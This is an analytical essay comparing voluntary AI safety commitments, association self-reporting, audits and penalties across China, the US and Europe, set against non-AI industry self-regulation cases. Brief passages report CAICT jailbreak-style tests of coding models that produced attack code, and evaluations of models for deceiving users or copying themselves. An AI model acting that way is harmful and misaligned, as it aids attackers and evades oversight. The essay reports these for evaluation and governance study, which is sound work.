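Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, which makes it possible to compare companies inside and outside a state-sponsored association. All three also signed the AIIA's commitments in December 2024, and all three are on METR's list of companies without a framework. Of the other 17 Seoul signatories, 12 published one. Three companies are too few to prove much, but the comparison shows no sign that belonging to the association made a company more likely to keep its international commitments.

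The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for slower development of advanced AI, has compared the two groups in more detail in a table on the Seoul commitments that covers eight developers. All five American developers had signed the commitments and published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. Some entries rely on the companies' own survey answers, including one that describes xAI's framework as substantially implemented.

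The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the Institute averaged their grades. The experts were much harder on xAI. They found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. Either xAI's practices had got worse or it had described them generously in its survey answer.

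| Developer | Signed Seoul | Signed AIIA commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade (score, maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Disputed, probably not | D- | D- (0.88) |
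| Alibaba | No | Yes | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F | F (0.33) |

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese developers average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages, and Mistral, a French company, scores below all three Chinese developers.

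Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is the most useful case because it made both sets of promises. In the Seoul commitments, it promised to publish a framework. The Institute's Seoul table lists one as published and partly implemented, but the Institute's 2026 index lists the company as having no published framework, and METR did not find one either. A published framework should be easy to find, so the table is probably wrong, or it includes a document that the other two assessments excluded as inadequate.

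The AIIA's commitments did not require Zhipu to have such a framework. They required only model documentation and the report that CAICT had requested for March 2025, and they do not oblige Zhipu or CAICT to publish that report. Zhipu could therefore have done everything the alliance asked without publishing anything that METR could list. The Future of Life Institute does consider Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese competitors, and Zhipu was the only one of the three to answer the 2026 survey.

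The index can't show whether the association contributed to Chinese developers' lower grades compared with American ones. All three Chinese developers in the index signed the AIIA's commitments and none of the others did, so any effect of the association can't be separated from other differences between China and the West. A fairer test would compare Chinese signatories with a Chinese developer that didn't sign, such as Moonshot AI, but the index doesn't cover Moonshot.

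Chinese developers also have less reason to publish, because the law already requires them to file public chatbots and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. The Institute thinks the Chinese ratings largely reflect this regulatory environment, and its reviewers criticise companies as completely passive if they leave the most extreme risks to the government. That is a reasonable criticism of a company's own strategy, but for enforcement, a private filing that an official can reject may be more useful than a public framework that nobody checks.

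The choice of indicators also affects the scores. The index's five indicators for voluntary commitments are reporting to the G7, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the Institute's own survey, and a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. The index omits the AIIA's commitments, so DeepSeek gets no credit for signing them, though it loses credit for not signing the Seoul commitments.

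### How a company rewrites its own promise

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company can change what it has promised by editing its own framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. The archive in METR's *Published company policies* contains nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026.

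Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back" and wants Anthropic to reverse it. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

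Anthropic's argument has some force, because it describes the same problem that the developer with the four-week tests faces. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The promise had since become harder to keep, and a commitment that lapses when keeping it becomes hard does little to restrain anyone. The same argument would also justify dropping almost any other burdensome precaution.

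Anthropic made the change openly, and anyone can compare the two versions, but no outsider had to agree to it. Under the new version, the company could comply fully without ever having to pause on its own, so an auditor who checked it against its current policy would find nothing wrong.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development together. According to the Institute, they would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Their proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would judge disputes. This is close to an argument for an association, because a body that all the rivals belonged to could combine these conditional offers into one rule and stop any single member from rewriting it. No signatory can edit the common text of the AIIA's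 commitments, but that text contains no promise to pause.

### Publicity and law

Public attention has made some difference. The Paris summit gave companies a date on which journalists would ask for their frameworks, and most signatories eventually had some form of framework to show. Meta rose from a D to a D+ in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework. But xAI fell from a D to an F over the same period, and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, missed the deadline and still had no full framework in the summer of 2026. Bad grades seem to influence mainly companies that already care what safety researchers think of them.

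Law probably has a wider effect. The Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing doesn't prove that the law was the cause, since companies revise these documents anyway. But xAI's case suggests that the law played a part, because the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and such a company has little reason to write a framework for its own sake.

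California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets the state enforce safety commitments that developers write themselves. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still lets a company weaken its framework, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by directly requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

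Neither law guarantees a good framework. The Institute's reviewers complained that even the updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, and a clear statement of who can stop a release. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, came last, but its rank is little evidence of how well the AI Act's penalties work, because the index's evidence cutoff came two months before the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models.

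### The promises of autumn 2026

The Trump administration returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft. The heads of Nvidia and Meta sounded out other executives before a lunch at the White House. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

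Under the accord, each company should have four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
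2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last layer has some merit because it makes somebody responsible for correction, which most voluntary promises don't do. But the accord had no penalties, and it had no dates when the companies signed it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

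The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is a large part of what an industry association does. The group has no charter or secretariat yet, and it doesn't represent the whole sector because Microsoft and Amazon are not in it. Still, the administration deals with its members together, and with some permanent staff the group could start to resemble a small government-backed association.

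It also involves some of the threat that Streeck and Schmitter thought such bargains need. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. The signatories therefore knew that the government could stop a launch, but they also knew that the president opposed new safety rules, so it is hard to say how seriously they took the threat of regulation.

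Six weeks later, on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered a different group for the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The next day's version, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian text does not. A company disputing what it had promised would first have to establish which version it signed.

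The most testable promise in the Paris Call is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. It applies to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of a model that others have downloaded. The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that has never allowed such an evaluation could claim that refusing one is its existing practice.

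The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this adds depends on the country, because an authority without such standards has nothing to enforce. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

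The White House accord became more definite on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

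An auditor could still change a good deal inside a company. If the developer in the earlier example ran its tests on an old version of the model, an auditor with access to the test records could find out in an afternoon. METR and the Future of Life Institute would probably never know, because they work from public documents.

What happens next is less certain. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to keep the contract, and the deadline for having an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the published terms don't require the board to tell the government, the other signatories or the public. An auditor raises the chance of detection, but in the compliance condition a higher chance of detection has no effect as long as the penalty is zero. The audit report might lead to a penalty through a lawsuit.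 If a model caused serious harm and the victims sued, their lawyers would ask for the report, and a board that had read about skimped tests and released the model anyway would struggle to defend that decision in court.

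## How associations check whether members comply

The AIIA relies mainly on what its members report about themselves, so it has less evidence than an auditor hired under the White House accord, who may be able to read a company's test records. A company signs the AIIA's commitments and then describes its safety practices to CAICT. CAICT may also test the company's models, and in 2026 it offered certificates to companies that entered its tests. Under the commitments, a company can sign and describe its practices without ever entering a test, and a bad test result is not a breach.

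### What the signatories disclosed

Companies have some reason to take CAICT's questions seriously. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that the AIIA's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer that expects future recommendations to become regulations too might use its answers to show the ministry which rules it could accept, but answers written for that purpose are unlikely to mention failures.

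By late July 2025, the number of signatories had grown from 17 to 22. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the newcomers as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and QiAnXin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of large models.

That month, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance. A public website presents 43 practices under the six commitments, including how companies organise their safety teams, what risk baselines they use, how they attack their own models to find faults, and how they respond to emergencies.

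CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies. If all 18 were signatories, four signatories disclosed nothing, and at least 13 of the original 17 took part. The reader who criticised AI Frontiers over DeepSeek said that DeepSeek was one of the 18, which is plausible, but these totals can't confirm it.

Forty-three practices is also a small number, since there would be 108 if each of the 18 companies had described one for each commitment. Either most companies skipped some commitments or CAICT merged similar answers. Merging seems likely, because Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of "common practices". It found them relatively generic, without detail on what individual companies do. Such summaries are hard to prove false because no particular company made the claims in them.

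CAICT's report includes a more useful disclosure, though from an American company. CAICT cites OpenAI's framework as an example of how a developer can define unacceptable risk, and describes it as having four risk levels and allowing the release only of models rated medium or lower. An outsider could check OpenAI's next release against that rule. For Alibaba, CAICT reports only that the company has set out compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

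There is no sign that anyone outside the companies verified the disclosures. When CAICT presented CnAISDA's framework in July 2025, it named testing and verification as a next step. In a report six months later, CAICT still described this as future work and suggested that controlled trials and cooperation with third parties could help ensure that disclosures were true. Some Chinese scholars want more than self-reporting. An essay by Dong (2026), for example, is titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

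The developer with the four-week tests could get through this process without lying. It could report that a team of experts attacks every model before release, and leave out that the team had only three days.

### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

CAICT has made more progress with its own testing. In April 2024 it launched a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, through the AIIA. More than 30 organisations took part in the project, which now has over a million test items. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged CAICT's clearly the most regularly updated. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he attributes this partly to the AIIA, which helps CAICT recruit companies to take part. An outside laboratory might find it harder to recruit them.

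In July 2025, CAICT published ratings of 15 coding models from three companies that had signed the commitments. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. All were open-source, so anyone could download and test them.

CAICT turned fragments of real open-source code into risky examples and combined them with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The data set has more than 15,000 test items, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. Models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code. CAICT was checking both for models that make mistakes and for models that help people do harm, for example by writing malware.

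It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Writing code from a description produced the worst results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced attack prompts and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

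These numbers are useful, and they reflect poorly on three of China's best-known developers, but CAICT anonymised most of the results when it published them in full in November 2025. The totals still show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high, because only four of the 15 models were rated low or controllable. They do not show who made the two high-risk models, and a customer choosing between Alibaba's Qwen models and Zhipu's GLM models would learn almost nothing from them.

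CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. In a joint test with Ant Group, itself a signatory, it found sensitive categories of content in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. But it did not name another Chinese reasoning model that produced far more harmful content under attack, describing it only as a domestic model released in 2025.

Neither Concordia AI nor ChinAI reports that anyone withdrew, repaired or retested the two high-risk models. The models' developers may have fixed the problems in later versions, but the commitments didn't require them to.

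The ratings are weak evidence of compliance because the companies had promised to test their models before release, whereas CAICT tested the models afterwards. A bad rating could mean that a developer skipped its tests, that its tests missed the problem, or that it found the problem and released the model anyway. Only skipping the tests would clearly break the commitment.

CAICT's choice of tests also matters. Its original benchmark included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the early 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, Ding notes that all 15 models in the hallucination results made things up more than 10 per cent of the time. He had concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests.

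CAICT itself acknowledges that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave the risk of losing control of advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought such a loss unlikely in the near term.

### Tests that companies sign up for

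For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and the use of agents in security work, among other subjects. One test assesses how autonomously an AI system can write code.

The weakness is that a company expecting a bad result can stay away. In theory, the market could solve this. Suppose ten developers would score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and customers assume that an untested model is as good as the average untested model. If nobody registers, that average is 55, so the five developers with higher scores gain by registering. The average of the rest then falls to 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 gain by registering too. This continues until only the worst developer is unregistered, and customers can infer from its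 absence that it would score badly.

The argument holds only if customers know about the test, notice which developers are missing from it and care about the score. Someone abroad who downloads a free Chinese model is unlikely to check whether CAICT has certified it. The argument also depends on developers publishing exact scores, but a certificate may show only that a model passed. A company with several models could also enter only its safest one.

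Elsewhere, companies' failure to answer surveys has been somewhat revealing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that none of the three companies with failing grades from the Future of Life Institute had answered its survey. But the grades were based partly on the survey answers, so not answering may itself have lowered these companies' grades.

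### Testing without the companies' permission

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids this problem by testing released models whether or not their developers volunteer. It runs them all through the same benchmarks, which cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area it measures how capable a model is and how well its safeguards work, then combines the two in a risk index. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens that reliably refuses to help make one can therefore have a lower index than a less capable model with weak safeguards.

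The platform covers American and Chinese models and names the model families. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest risk index among the models tested had risen over a year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families were consistently low. Those for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and then fell, at least in some areas.

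The makers of those three Chinese model families had all signed the AIIA's commitments. Better training methods or pressure from foreign customers could explain the fall just as well as the commitments could.

The 2026 findings are less reassuring. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, shortly after the launch of the platform's second version, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version measures risk differently, that could explain some of the rise. Even so, readers could not get such a warning about a particular developer from CAICT's ratings of coding models, which are anonymised.

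Chinese institutions are capable of running such tests. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a framework with explicit red lines. An accompanying technical report evaluated 18 models for signs that they could, for example, deceive users or copy themselves. The AIIA could adopt similar tests.

Concordia AI cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and it has no access to the records of the developer's own tests. An association with the right to inspect those records could catch a developer that skimped on testing, but the AIIA's commitments do not give it that right.

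### Keidanren's climate plan

Self-reporting by Japanese industry lasted longer and is better documented. Keidanren, the country's main business federation, published a Voluntary Action Plan on the Environment in June 1997, six months before the Kyoto climate conference. The plan's overall goal was to bring carbon dioxide emissions from industry and energy production in 2010 below their 1990 level. Keidanren later applied the target to average emissions over 2008 to 2012, to match the Kyoto Protocol.

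Industry associations set the targets for their own sectors and could choose from four measures: total emissions, total energy use, or either of these per unit of output. The choice made a considerable difference. If an industry cuts emissions per unit by 10 per cent while output grows by 20 per cent, it meets a 10 per cent per-unit target, but its total emissions rise by 8 per cent.

Checks were quite thorough for a voluntary plan. Every year, the associations reported their results and Keidanren published them. Government advisory councils questioned the associations about the figures, and from 2002 a committee of outside experts assessed whether Keidanren's procedure was transparent and reliable. The associations also had to explain why their emissions had changed, for instance because production had fallen or electricity had become cleaner.

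Keidanren met its overall goal. Across the 34 industries the goal covered, average emissions in 2008 to 2012 were about 12 per cent below their 1990 level.

Critics, including environmental groups, argued that industries had chosen targets they expected to reach anyway. Keidanren replied that Japanese factories were already among the most efficient in the world, which made further savings expensive, and that companies treated a public promise as binding. Several industries passed their targets years early, which is good evidence for the critics' claim. The plan's overall effect is harder to judge, because production fell sharply in the 2008 financial crisis and almost every large industry took part, leaving no good comparison group.

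The annual reports did help expose the easy targets. When they showed that an industry had beaten its target years early, the government's councils could ask for a tougher one, and many industries raised their targets in 2007. This could work for AI safety too, if developers reported on the same measures every year and somebody with influence read the reports.

But the plan reported results by industry, so one steel company's good results could obscure another's bad ones. The government addressed this with a separate law, which from 2006 required large emitters to report their individual emissions, and it published the figures. Even the industry totals were fairly trustworthy, though, because factories buy their fuel and electricity from suppliers that also keep records. An AI company's safety tests, by contrast, leave records mainly on its own computers.

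### Peer-to-peer lending in China

Peer-to-peer lending platforms were supposed to match savers with borrowers over the internet, with the savers bearing the risk. Many platforms instead guaranteed returns or pooled savers' money, and some made up borrowers. One of the largest, Ezubao, had taken more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people when it collapsed at the end of 2015.

The National Internet Finance Association began work a few months later, in March 2016. China's central bank led its creation, and a former deputy governor of the bank became its first head. In October 2016 the association published a disclosure standard for these lenders with 96 items, 65 of them mandatory. A revision a year later raised the total to 126 items, 109 of them mandatory.

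Members had to report who owned and ran the platform, how much it had lent, how many people had lent and borrowed, and how many loans were overdue. The association published figures for individual platforms on a website, using common definitions. On paper, this was much better than the AIIA's disclosures or Keidanren's industry averages.

But the figures came from the platforms, which could invent both borrowers and repayments. Some platforms reported no overdue loans, which could be true if the platform or a guarantor repaid savers whenever a borrower defaulted. Savers might take this as a sign of safe lending when the platform was running out of money.

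The association also covered only a minority of the platforms. In August 2017 the banking regulator issued disclosure rules for the whole sector, so a lender could no longer avoid disclosure by staying out of the association. But outsiders still had no reliable way to check the loans behind the figures.

Hundreds of platforms failed in the summer of 2018, and savers protested in several cities. The authorities then wound the industry down. China had about 5,000 platforms at the peak and none by mid-November 2020. That August, the head of the banking regulator said savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. Better disclosure could have warned savers earlier, though it might not have saved a business with so many bad loans. An official association's website may also have made some weak platforms look respectable.

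### Which reports were informative

| Check | Common measure | Results named | Could outsiders check? | Could companies stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA disclosures, 2025 | No | No detailed results for individual companies | No sign that anyone did | Yes |
| CAICT's coding tests, 2025 | Yes | Mostly anonymised | Yes, for the models, because anyone could download them | Not once a model was open-source |
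| CAICT's 2026 round | Within each test | Promised | CAICT could test what companies entered | Yes |
| Concordia AI's platform | Yes | By model family | Yes, for released models | Only by not releasing a model |
| Keidanren's plan | No, four measures | By industry | Partly, through energy records and reviews | Yes, though most large industries joined |
| Internet finance association | Yes | By platform | Not reliably | Yes, until the regulator's rules of 2017 |

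Outside access seems to matter most. The peer-to-peer lenders reported on a common measure under their own names, and were eventually required to, but the reports still misled people because nobody could reliably check them. Requiring the reports may even have added to the harm, if savers assumed that the state had verified them.

An association also needs to name the developers it tests so that someone can act on the results. In 2025, CAICT had the access and a common measure, and it found serious weaknesses, but it withheld most of the names. This spared the developers embarrassment that might have made them improve. Companies may be more willing to cooperate if they aren't named. Their cooperation matters little for testing open-source models, which CAICT can do without it, but matters more for internal records, which CAICT can't get any other way.

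Common measures would have helped Keidanren's reviewers, who had to compare industries that counted different things, but associations can add them after access and names. Compulsory participation matters most when outsiders cannot download the product. For a closed model, an association could require every member to file the exact version it tested, the dates, the tests and the scores. It could then let an inspector compare a sample of these filings with the original logs. A developer that tested an old version, or stopped testing after three days, would have to falsify its records to hide it.

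## Penalties that associations impose by themselves

An inspector who compares a developer's filing with the original logs may find that the tests lasted three days instead of four weeks. The association must then decide what to do about a member that pays its dues and may be the best-known company in the industry. Without help from the state, it has six main options.

| Penalty | When it hurts a large firm | When the association loses more than the firm |
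|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Senior managers didn't know about the breach, or care what their peers think | Other members hear that the firm ignored the warning and nothing followed |
| Public naming | Customers, staff or investors read the list and can go elsewhere | The public trusts the firm more than the association, or blames the whole industry |
| Loss of a certificate | Buyers insist on the certificate | The firm sells just as well without it, so other members stop paying for theirs |
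| Fine from a deposit | The deposit is larger than the gain from the breach, and somebody else holds the money | The firm goes to court, or refuses to pay a new deposit |
| Suspension | Membership provides something the firm uses every week | The firm learns to do without it |
| Expulsion | Firms outside the association struggle to do business | The firm carries on, now free of the rules, and the association loses its dues and its data |

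The American chemical industry has tried several of these penalties. Since 1989 its main manufacturers' association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has required members to follow Responsible Care, a code on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Pressure on laggards grew slowly, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. At first only a consultant knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the board let one of its committees see the laggards' names, and board members and staff urged those firms to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the council said it had never expelled anyone.

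The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members handle and deliver the manufacturers' products, was much tougher. It suspended several companies that missed its first reporting deadline in 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused an outside check of their written policies. After members voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more companies that refused them.

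The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short. A distributor without an audit could therefore lose its suppliers. Many distributors were also tired of a different audit for each manufacturer and wanted a common one. The manufacturers' association had no similar leverage over its own members. But even the distributors' association kept secret the names of the companies it expelled, so manufacturers could not use the list to decide whom to avoid.

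### China's self-discipline prices

Deposits had a harder test in China. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, several neighbouring countries devalued their currencies, which made Chinese exports less competitive. Unsold steel, aluminium, cement and copper piled up, firms cut prices to clear their stocks, and price wars broke out in one industry after another. Scott Kennedy, who was researching business lobbying at the time, recalls in *Involution and Industry Self-Discipline* that industry associations brought producers together and set minimum prices, which they called "self-discipline prices". One commentator praised OPEC and wanted Chinese industries to create small versions of it.

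It is hard to say how far the state was behind this. Kennedy writes that the members goaded their associations into acting. But many of the associations were former government bureaus, some of them from the State Economic and Trade Commission. After lobbying, the commission agreed to let the associations try. In the subtitle of *The Price of Competition* (2008), Kennedy called the campaign a failed government effort. Officials were directly involved in the case of soda ash, a raw material for glass. According to Glassonline's *China* (1998), a state bureau and the industry's association organised a meeting of the ten largest producers in September 1998 to plan output limits and closer supervision. Independent local associations in Wenzhou, a centre of private business, also tried to coordinate their members' prices.

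Some associations made firms pay a deposit, which a firm would supposedly forfeit if it sold below the minimum price. The association already had the money, so it didn't need to collect a fine, but it still had to find out which firms were breaking the rule. Most industries had many producers selling all over the country, despite barriers between provinces, and the associations found it almost impossible to monitor them all.

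In almost every case Kennedy could document, the pact failed. Companies routinely broke their pledges, and the associations could not discipline them. A firm with full warehouses needed cash, and the higher its competitors kept their prices, the more customers it could win by cutting its own.

Local governments had little reason to help, because a city that depended on a steel mill for jobs and taxes would hardly want it to lose orders for the sake of a national price. Kennedy puts the easy money available to firms and their local government patrons first among the causes of the 2025 price wars, because a company with enough funds can sell at a loss indefinitely. Such a company can also afford to lose a deposit.

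The central government was divided as well. The State Development and Planning Commission, the country's central planning agency, thought the pacts encroached on its authority. It argued in free-market terms that they violated the Price Law and the rules on unfair competition, and it won. The government later adopted an anti-monopoly law and other rules that forbid competitors to coordinate in this way.

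Kennedy does not name the industries that did better. His explanation suggests that concentrated industries had the best chance, since ten soda ash producers are easier to watch than hundreds of cement works. But the soda ash meeting shows only that the producers planned to limit output. They may have cheated, as producers in other industries did.

A pact can last even when it covers many firms. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Quite a few succeeded in industries with many firms, and these almost always relied on an association. The successful cartels put more effort into monitoring than into punishment, for example by selling through a joint agency or reporting regularly to a third party. The Chinese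 associations seem to have worked in the wrong order, taking deposits before they had a way to tell which firms should lose them.

### The solar and polysilicon pacts

China's solar industry is a better test of Kennedy's explanation, because part of it is highly concentrated. In late 2024, the China Photovoltaic Industry Association began organising self-discipline agreements in response to overcapacity and falling prices. OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls* reports that the association also set indicative minimum prices and explored quotas for production and sales.

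The most ambitious plan was for polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. The six largest producers had about 78 per cent of the industry's capacity (nearly 2.5 million of 3.2 million tonnes). *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that they wanted to raise about 50 billion yuan (7 billion dollars) to buy and idle roughly a third of China's production. This would have reduced the need for penalties, because an idle plant can't exceed its quota.

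In December 2025 the producers set up a company to carry out the plan. It had registered capital of only 3 billion yuan, and pv magazine's *China's first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025) reported that many core elements were still undefined, including the quotas, the target price and how much capacity to buy.

On 6 January 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, summoned the association and the producers to a closed meeting and warned them about monopoly risks. They had to stop coordinating production, sales and prices, according to pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* (2026). TaiyangNews' *China Warns Polysilicon Firms Over Monopoly Risks* adds that they had until 20 January to submit corrective plans. A pledge on prices by China's carmakers had met a similar objection in 2023.

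Polysilicon contracts for 2026 delivery fell about 12 per cent between 7 and 9 January, as news of the meeting spread. Traders had evidently expected the coordination to keep prices up. Trivium China's *Regulators strike down solar industry consolidation efforts* (2026) reports that the industry had already stepped up its coordinated production cuts in the preceding months.

This is consistent with Kennedy's view that pacts fail when there are too many firms to watch. A small group with most of the capacity got further than the fragmented industries of the 1990s before the regulator stopped them. But the plan did not run long enough to show whether the six would have kept to their quotas. As in earlier cases, parts of the state were in conflict. China's leaders and several government bodies had spent 2025 urging companies to restrain production or prices, and the market regulator then stopped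 an industry that was trying to do so.

The producers tried again with a narrower agreement. On 6 August 2026, after the regulators had issued guidance on pricing, eight companies, including the original six, signed a pact in Shanghai. They promised not to sell below cost and to phase out outdated capacity (Xiao, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing pact*). TaiyangNews' *Eight Chinese Polysilicon Makers Agree To Fair Pricing* calls the agreement binding. A ban on selling below cost is easier to defend in law than a common price, but it may be harder to enforce. Unless the signatories agree on one figure for cost, a company accused of breaking the pact can produce accounts showing that its own costs are below its price.

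It is too early to say whether the new pact works. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon News* reports that producers' profit margins improved in the third quarter of 2026, but they also improved for producers in Germany and Malaysia, who had not signed the pact. It also reports that polysilicon futures have traded far below the current price since the regulator threatened measures against dumping, so traders may not expect that price to last.

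### Loot boxes in Korea

Naming violators costs less than idling factories, and Korea's video game industry relied on it for several years. In 2015 the industry's association introduced a code that asked companies to disclose the odds for loot boxes, which are in-game items that players pay for without knowing what they will get. Players want to know the odds because the reward might be worthless or extremely rare.

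The Korea Game Industry Association, whose members include NCSoft, Nexon and Netmarble, was responsible for the code. A separate body, the Korea Game Policy Self-Regulation Organization (GSOK), monitored games and published monthly reports. By 2020 most domestic companies disclosed their item odds, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Only Chinese Games Benefit"...The Paradox of 'Game Item Probability Disclosure'*. Violations were easy to detect because anyone who opened a game could see whether it displayed the odds.

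Foreign companies were a bigger problem. One of GSOK's lists named at least 16 games that did not comply. PocketGamer.biz's *Major mobile titles not compliant with South-Korean gacha laws* mentions Dota 2, Apex Legends, Rise of Kingdoms and Last Fortress. Although the headline says "laws", the rules were still voluntary. These games have players all over the world, few of whom would have heard of GSOK. A publisher with no office in Korea also had less reason to worry about its reputation with Korean officials.

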